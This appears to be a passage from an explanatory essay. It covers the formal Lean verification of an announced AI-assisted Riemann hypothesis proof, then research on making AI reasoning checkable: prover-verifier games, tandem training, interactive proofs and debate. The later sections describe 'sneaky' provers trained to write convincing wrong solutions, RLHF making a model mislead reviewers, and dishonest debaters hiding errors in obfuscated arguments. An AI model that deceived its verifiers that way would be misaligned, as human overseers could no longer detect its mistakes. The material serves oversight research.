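Buzzard's argument doesn't help when there is no proof yet. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million problems, is still open. The formal statement mentioned earlier, which needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions, is a proposed addition to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of unsolved problems in Lean. It is so long because Mathlib doesn't yet have concepts such as the cycle class map, which translates geometric shapes into algebraic data. Reading the definitions would take at least 50 hours. Since nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, mistakes in either direction are dangerous.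 An AI might prove a statement that is too weak, or disprove one that is too strong, without settling the conjecture itself.

### The Riemann hypothesis arrives without a paper

When s is greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, the conjecture limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value, and thousands of published results assume it.

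On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude over the previous six weeks. He released a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no paper. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), the files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which goes through Buzzard's four questions in order.

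For the first question, whether the formal statement is right, they could point to a definition already in Mathlib. The hypothesis, as defined there, is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this definition by removing one condition at a time. Without the condition about even numbers, −2 would be a counterexample.

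The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If it had given 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false without the condition that s isn't 1. David Loeffler's first version left out that condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the work more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so experts had examined the statement well before anyone had an interest in getting a proof of it accepted.

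The second question is whether the code compiles. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled it, and the proof files they exported were identical.

The third question is whether the code proves the right statement. To check this, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Alpöge's theorem matches that statement, according to both comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, the checker with its own soundness proof.

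The fourth question is whether the proof exploits a fault in a checker. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged most of the results on the day of the announcement:

| Checker | Result | Time or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about an hour and a half after compilation |
| Nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
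| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | Five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined to check the proof because they didn't support a data type it uses. A newer version of con-leche supported that type, and con-ron later accepted the proof.

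Running several checkers was especially worthwhile here because, as Maier points out, some of the code skips the checks in Lean's ordinary front end. The faults found that summer generally required such code.

The official kernel took longer than the other checkers to check the exported proof. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had accepted the export. Maier reports that this run had still not produced a result on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard had been waiting for comparator to finish. The delay left a minor gap in the evidence, since the same kernel had already accepted the compiled files and several other checkers had accepted the export.

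### The classical and the generalised hypothesis

The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release proves five theorems, three of which extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe how primes fall into groups, such as those that leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. On 26 November, the Lean groups had still certified only the classical result, according to Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

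The kernels had accepted all five theorems, and con-leche had matched them with the separate file of statements. The certification leaves Buzzard's first question unanswered for the generalised results, because Mathlib defines the L-functions but Alpöge's release supplied the statements about them. All five theorems come to only 19 lines, including Mathlib's definition of the classical hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to an explanation of why they have the intended meaning. Mathematicians also use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for larger families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

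Two of the new statements concern zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that including 0 would make both statements false, because some L-functions have zeros there. As with Axiom's list, a proof rules out that mistake. It wouldn't have ruled out a range that was too narrow, so someone still had to check the upper limit of 1.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

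Volunteers soon tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the shortened version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

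On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers published a version they had rewritten with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. A more readable edition, with explanations and a guide to its structure, has about 300,000. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a large cloud machine, but the compact edition takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

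By the next day, Rubinstein had put the compact edition through comparator and six kernels, and all of them accepted it. The run took five hours. Rubinstein's cluster doesn't allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check with the sandbox and got the same result.

Most of the original length and computation was therefore unnecessary. If the Fermat proof is as wasteful as its duplicated files suggest, a rewrite could probably shorten it too.

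### Sharing the work of reading definitions

| Result | Lines of proof | Lines of statement outside Mathlib | Machine needed | Time to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 1 | 96 cores and 512 GB for a build of almost six hours | Two days for Anthropic's own rebuild, then outside tools |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Buzzard gives no total | About 5,600 | Buzzard gives no figure | Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked the sporadic groups by 12 November |
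| Hodge conjecture | No proof | More than 10,000 | None yet | Still open |
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | 1, or 17 for all five theorems | A large cloud machine for 21 hours to compile, and about 100 GB of memory to run comparator | One day |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact | 76,000 | The same | 12 cores and 24 GB for one or two hours to compile | One day |

The longest proof in the table was among the quickest to gain acceptance, because volunteers had already done the slow part. Suppose ten projects each prove a theorem that depends on the same 5,600 lines of definitions, which take 28 hours to review. Reviewing a separate version for each project would take 280 hours, but a reviewer needs to read a shared version only once, and comparator can confirm that each theorem uses it.

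Using shared definitions also tests them. Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals zero at the negative even numbers, as it should. Someone combined Alpöge's theorem with an earlier formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A serious mistake in the definition of ζ would probably have blocked one of these proofs.

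A library like this is only as trustworthy as its reviewers, and they are short of time. In mid-2026 Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Claude judged that the Fermat files would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules, even before anyone considered the mathematics. An AI-generated library such as Tau Ceti can grow much faster because additions don't have to wait for human review, but its definitions lack the scrutiny that made Mathlib's definitions useful in November.

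As a compromise, people could review only the definitions and leave the proofs to the kernel. For Tau Ceti, that would mean reading about 2% of the code behind Axiom's statement. Reviewers would also have to keep up with changes. The two versions of the Riemann proof contain the same statements, character for character, but use different releases of Mathlib. Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions had changed, and acknowledges that nobody has formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent.

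### True, but why?

Alpöge and Claude produced written versions of the argument, but they ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish them. Reading them at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the proof. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester found the length more surprising than the claim itself.

Readers have begun to work out how the argument fits together. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas of the code, divides it into three stages:

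1. The proof builds certain weighted sums over the primes up to x, and shows that they never rise much above √x in ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would be incompatible with that bound, so there is none.
3. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none on the left either.

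Mathematicians know how to do the last two stages, and the atlas project checked them separately in Lean, assuming the bound. Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A mathematician can now see why the inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why the inequality holds.

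Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to a written argument of less than 1,300 pages. Jay got this figure by scaling down the 250,000 pages in proportion to the number of lines, but compact code probably needs more explanation per line, so the real figure could be much higher.

A written account will also need a separate check. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof OpenAI supplied doesn't match the written proof. Likewise, Lean's acceptance of Alpöge's code will not show that a later paper explains it correctly.

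A readable proof can still be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months studying the draft. Within hours of the post, several readers had used AI models to look for mistakes and told Vakil about problems they had found.

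Mathematicians mostly accept that Alpöge's theorem is true but regard the work as unfinished. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are and puts Alpöge's last. Torres reports that Aaronson expected the proof to stand but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean", and thought extracting the ideas would take years. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

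De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Alpöge hasn't yet supplied a proof by that definition. But the definition doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and many people who rely on the hypothesis only need it to be true. For example, a number theorist whose theorem began "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" can now delete the assumption.

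Someone who wants to prove the next theorem has more use for the ideas in a proof. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for solving a problem first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining them, refereeing them and finding better ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules already reward some of this. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute will not pay for a formally verified proof until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it.

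## Training models to write solutions people can check

Mathematicians are still working out the ideas in the Riemann proof. Developers could spare readers some of this work by training models to write solutions that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to do this with school arithmetic.

They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family in the usual way, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It got much better at solving the problems, but it wrote longer solutions, began working out the same answer in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

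The team then rewarded the model for also convincing a much smaller model, the verifier. They hoped that if a small model could judge the solutions, people could also follow them and tell which were right.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems with known answers, and from 100,000 similar problems that the team generated with ChatGPT. Half were for training the prover, the larger model that writes the solutions, and half were for training the verifier. Each round had two phases:

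1. **The verifier learns to score solutions.** It receives equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, written by the original prover and by the provers of earlier rounds, and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. **The prover learns to convince the verifier.** One model plays two roles, assigned at random. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.

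The team then adds the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round. They ran five rounds, starting both models from their original state each time.

To calculate the reward, the team took the verifier's scores for several solutions to one problem and subtracted their average. A solution with an above-average score earned that score if it suited the role and lost it if it didn't. Every other solution got −1. For example:

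| Solution | Score compared with the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In this example the helpful prover is penalized more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but fairly convincing one. The team also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect the two roles settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the arithmetic.

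The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In the first round, one of its solutions included speculation about the relatives of people who sell lemonade. By the third round, a solution could be correct except for one step. In one problem, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky prover adds up the rooms correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25. The correct answer is 2.875, so they need three gallons instead of four, and each owes $75 instead of $100.

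### What reviewers could judge in 45 seconds

To find out whether people benefited too, the team asked 75 reviewers to judge whether solutions were valid. The reviewers saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, had 45 seconds for each one, and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgements.

According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reviewers made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model trained heavily for correct answers alone. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most. With prover-verifier training, reviewers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model, which was much worse at arithmetic.

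The method made the prover less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI says the method achieved half of the improvement that came from training only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% with the method and 80% with training only for correct answers. The size of the tax depends partly on when the correctness-only training stops, since an earlier version of that model would have been less accurate but easier to read.

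The evidence on whether the sneaky solutions fooled people is weaker. In a pilot study, ten reviewers became less accurate on these solutions over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

### From arithmetic to larger designs

Solutions that were legible to a small model were also legible to people. This is the most useful finding, because a company can run a small model far more often than it can hire reviewers. The verifier had only about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went much the same way with verifiers up to about a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions turned into gibberish.

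A verifier as large as the prover didn't work either. The prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

Even a verifier of a suitable size isn't sound in the way a proof assistant's kernel should be. The team attacked each verifier by training new sneaky provers against it for up to 8,000 steps. Some of these attacks worked on the thousandth-size verifier until the fourth round. It resisted them afterwards, but it might not resist a longer attack or a more capable prover.

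The method also needs problems with known answers, which nobody has for a new compiler or chip. Long designs are also harder to check. Suppose reviewers judge a short passage correctly 95% of the time, and a design consists of 100 such passages, one of them faulty. They would probably find the fault, but they would also raise about five false alarms. They could still miss a fault caused by two sound passages that don't fit together.

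Checking a research mathematics paper may not be much easier than writing it, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested AI systems on research problems and had at least two experts referee each solution. On two of the problems, referees found at least one solution whose approach might work but which people would need substantial effort to repair.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

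Part of the legibility tax may be avoidable. OpenAI's prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting these tasks between two models. Kim and Lee did so with small models based on Llama 2. They trained a solver to produce correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translated solutions had the right answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone.

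Kim and Lee's own version of OpenAI's method reached only 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the second model, because their single prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation also needn't show how the solver reached its answer, which is a problem for someone trying to find out what the solver was doing, though not for someone checking the answer.

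In tandem training, a model and a weaker partner write each solution together. After each word, a coin toss decides which of them writes the next one. The model earns a reward only if the final answer is right, so training favors text that its partner can continue. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model that used a special arithmetic notation unfamiliar to its partner. Use of the notation fell from 99% to zero within 20 training updates, and the model remained more accurate than its partner.

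*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to competition mathematics, with a copy of the model from before training as the partner. The trained model did about as well alone as one trained in the usual way. When the model and its partner took turns, one reasoning step at a time, they scored 99.8% as high as the model did alone. After the usual training, the figure was 94.3%. The score is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts. The pair's success doesn't prove that the partner understood the model's reasoning, because the partner may have corrected mistakes or worked partly on its own.

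Current models still have this problem. Jiao and colleagues mention that in some puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plans its moves in an algebraic shorthand it invented.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a legibility tax in 12 existing models. They gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be less helpful, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. A capable model can therefore be legible, at least to other models.

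All four of these studies measured legibility to models, so they neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's result about people.

### When wrong answers are convincing

A solution that is pleasant to read can still mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots that rewards a model for answers people are likely to prefer. Reviewers had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about stories and 18.3% on programming tasks, while the model got no better at either.

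In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in this experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the stories. Under those conditions, the chatbot had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

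When they reran one version of the story task with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the test with people. They accept that rewarding human approval can encourage a model to mislead, so their criticism is about how often this happens in ordinary training.

People can also misjudge answers from models that were not trained to persuade them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated AI answers tended to favour dense ones with many references, even when the references were poor. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's decisions did not improve overall.

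AI judges have a similar weakness. According to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic grader called ProofGrader gave too much credit to wrong competition proofs that used sophisticated-looking methods. One proof contained an elaborate argument about the heights of paths that required the paths not to cross, but included no check that they didn't.

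These results support the way OpenAI measured legibility. Its team counted how often reviewers correctly judged whether a solution was valid. If the team had only asked reviewers which solutions seemed clear, a persuasive but wrong solution could have scored well.

### Shortening and splitting machine proofs

Readers who want to know why a theorem is true may need a clearer version of its Lean proof, and AI can write one. The kernel and comparator can check the rewrite like any other proof, so nobody has to trust it.

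Sphere packing shows how much a rewrite can remove. The problem is to find the densest arrangement of identical spheres in a given number of dimensions. The Kepler conjecture is the three-dimensional case. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in 8 dimensions in 2016, and soon afterwards she and four colleagues solved it in 24.

In 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalise the 8-dimensional proof in Lean. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the company's AI system, Gauss, finished it in five days. The team had expected to take another six months. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, working from the original paper.

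The code peaked at 500,000 lines, and Gauss cut it to about 200,000. Hales gives these figures for the 24-dimensional proof, but Math, Inc.'s total includes about 70,000 lines that existed before work on that proof began. Scientific American puts the 24-dimensional part at around 120,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading the shortened code would take 1,000 hours instead of 2,500, which is still far more than most people would spend.

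Shorter code isn't always clearer, either. The more readable edition of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one.

Readers usually benefit more from a good division into parts. For the 8-dimensional proof, people wrote a detailed blueprint before Gauss joined the project, as EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes. A blueprint explains a proof in ordinary language, one named lemma at a time, and links each lemma to its formal version. The project's page, *Sphere Packing in Lean*, also has a graph of which results depend on which. In outline, the argument has three steps:

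1. Any function that meets certain conditions gives an upper limit on how densely spheres can fill the space. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies proved this in 2003.
2. Viazovska found such a function for 8 dimensions. The limit it gives is exactly the density of a known arrangement, the E8 lattice.
3. No arrangement can therefore be denser than E8.

A reader can see why the third step follows from the first two without knowing how Viazovska found the function, which was the hard part. Someone who wants more detail can read the lemmas behind the second step. The kernel checks that the formal lemmas combine to prove the theorem, so readers can choose how much of the proof to read.

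Writing a formal proof by hand can also teach people the argument. Scientific American reports that Hariharan's team had planned for part of the 8-dimensional work to become a student's undergraduate thesis, but Gauss finished it first.

### A true theorem with a false explanation

AI can also write the explanations in a blueprint, but the kernel doesn't check ordinary language. Suppose Lean accepts a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and an AI explains that this is because n² and n are both even. That explanation is false, even though the theorem is true. If n is 3, then n² and n are 9 and 3, which are both odd but add up to 12.

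This kind of mistake matters when someone reuses the idea. A reader who believed the explanation would conclude that n² + 2n is also always even, but it equals 15 when n is 3.

As with Hickey's readable certificates, the reader can test the explanation by asking for a Lean proof of what it claims. If it claims that n² is always even, no such proof exists. But Lean can't check claims that have no formal version, such as "the main idea is in the second lemma."

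Errors in AI explanations are common enough to matter. At the 4% error rate in Hickey's SaltBench experiment, a 50-sentence explanation would contain about two false sentences.

OpenAI's training method would need changes to remove these errors. Its grader checked only the final number, which worked fairly well because bad arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer. But an explanation of a theorem that Lean has checked ends with a true conclusion however bad the reasoning is, so the same grader would always mark it correct. To train a model to explain proofs well, developers would have to grade the steps. Lean could check the steps that someone had stated formally, and people would have to judge the rest.

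## Interactive proofs and debate: a weak checker and a stronger prover

The small verifier in OpenAI's experiment eventually resisted the attacks its developers tried, but a more capable prover might still have fooled it. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a much stronger guarantee. For a very large class of exact claims, a weak verifier can avoid being fooled by a prover with unlimited computing power.

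In an interactive proof, the verifier questions the prover and chooses some of its questions at random. The definition in MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) requires that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3, and that no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange and taking the majority result makes the probability of either error as small as desired.

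Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for exactly the questions in PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the questions a program can answer with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if the program takes exponentially long. They include questions whose "no" answers may have no short certificate, such as whether some route visits every town exactly once. The verifier needs both randomness and conversation. According to lecture notes from Georgetown University, only NP claims can be proved by conversation without randomness, and many people suspect the same is true of randomness without conversation.

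### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol is the main building block of Shamir's proof. Take g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y, and suppose a prover claims that its values at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 10. Those values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, so the claim is true. Four values are easy to add, but with 60 variables there would be more than 10¹⁸.

All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100. The prover first adds the values of g for y = 0 and y = 1 and leaves x as an unknown, X, which gives 4X + 3. The verifier checks that the values of this expression at 0 and 1 add up to 10, then picks a random number for x. The prover and verifier then do the same for y. At the end, the verifier calculates g once itself. The table also shows the case of a prover who falsely claims that the sum is 11.

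| Step | Prover claims 10 | Prover claims 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a line in X | 4X + 3 | 5X + 3 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| Verifier picks 5 and works out the line's value there | 23 | 28 |
| Prover sends a line in Y | 13Y + 5 | 18Y + 5 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 5 + 23 = 28 |
| Verifier picks 7 and works out the line's value there | 96 | 131, or 30 modulo 101 |
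| Verifier calculates g(5, 7) | 96, so it accepts | 96, so it rejects |

A prover with a false sum can't send the true line, 4X + 3, because its values add up to 10. It has to send a different line, and two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values of X. Unless the verifier happens to pick that value, the prover must still defend a false number in the next round, where it faces the same difficulty. Its chance of fooling the verifier over the two rounds is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

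Extra computing power doesn't help the prover cheat, because its chance of success is limited by how often two lines can meet. A larger modulus makes that chance negligible. With 60 variables, each appearing only to the first power, and a 128-bit prime as the modulus, it is below one in 10³⁶.

The verifier's work stays small, but the prover still has to add up all the values. The claim that a formula has no solution can be written as a claim that a certain sum is zero, so sum-check could in principle replace the 200-terabyte certificate for the Pythagorean triples problem. But with the obvious sum, the prover would have to add a term for every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825, and the number of colourings has more than 2,300 digits. Later protocols, called doubly efficient, also keep the prover's work manageable. They need an exact description of the computation, and one such protocol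 in MIT's notes works best when many of the computation's steps can run in parallel.

### What the guarantee needs

The claim must be exact, the prover must not be able to predict the verifier's random choices, and the verifier must calculate correctly. For example, a prover who knew that the verifier would pick 5 could support the false sum of 11 by sending 60X + 26. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 26 and 86, which add up to 112, or 11 modulo 101. Its value at 5 is 326, or 23 modulo 101, which is the correct value. The prover could answer honestly from then on, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

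Human judgment doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. A question like "Is this contract fair?" has no exact form. People also tend to look for mistakes in predictable places, and they make mistakes themselves. A computer can supply the random numbers, but that leaves the other two problems.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds when a computation consults a black box, which answers questions but has no known formula. The last step of sum-check suggests why. The original claim was about zeros and ones, but the verifier had to calculate g(5, 7), and it needed a formula to do that. A black box such as a lawyer can say whether a contract is fair with a certain clause (1) or without it (0), but not how fair it is when the clause is set to 5.

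### Two provers who disagree

Debate adds a second prover to get around this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems by having them debate copies of themselves, as they train programs to play Go.

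The paper illustrates this with counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also give the count for each half, and it answers 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Its opponent challenges the second figure, which should be 10. The first debater then splits that range in the same way, and repeated splitting soon narrows the dispute to a single number, such as 91, that the first debater has counted as prime. The judge has to check only the additions and that number (91 is 7 × 13).

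With perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE through debate, even if the judge is a black box. But debate gives a weaker kind of protection than an interactive proof because the opponent has to find the lie, whereas sum-check's random questions expose it without anyone knowing where it is. Irving and colleagues therefore base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether that is true in a given setting.

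"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, as they could in a debate in ordinary language.

### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

The 2018 theorem also lets the honest debater use unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In the 2023 protocols, the honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem. One debater writes out its whole argument, the other disputes one step, and people judge only that step.

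One version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose an AI reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves one out because it expects 75% of people to find a clear flaw in it. If the other AI objects, human raters judge that study, and the first AI wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the review. But even if a small shift in people's answers changes the probability of the final result by no more than the size of that shift, the constants in the paper give about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A practical version would presumably use far fewer and accept a weaker guarantee.

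A more serious limitation is that the debater must write out an argument in which people could judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Debaters could avoid writing it all out by splitting a claim into parts and arguing about only one, as in the example with primes, but this works only if the honest debater knows which part is wrong.

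*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and supports this by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these supporting claims is false but can't say which. If the debaters split the ranges further, almost every part contains no factors.

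A sound long argument looks much the same to the judge. One debater says every step is probably right, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and the steps the judge checks are fine. If one step in a million is wrong, checking 100 at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. It can keep adding plausible claims, each with about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, until together they seem to support the answer.

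### Betting on where the mistake is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each of these is to be true.
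3. The prover picks one and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It can also decline to bet.
4. They split that claim in turn, and so on until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose one of a program's ten functions is faulty, but neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each function a 90% chance of being correct. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the function is correct, and loses 0.9 otherwise, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can also reject the claim that the whole program works, because it assigns a 100% chance to one function being faulty.

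By the main theorem, for any prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation than the prover, that keeps a dishonest prover's average gain close to zero. An honest prover can still earn a positive reward if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A conclusion that depends on ten steps all being right has ρ = 10.

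This requirement determines how much work the protocol saves. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. Splitting each claim into ten smaller ones, six times over, produces a million simple claims. If ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 4,000 debates. If every step matters and ρ is 10, it needs on the order of a million, so debate saves no work over checking every step.

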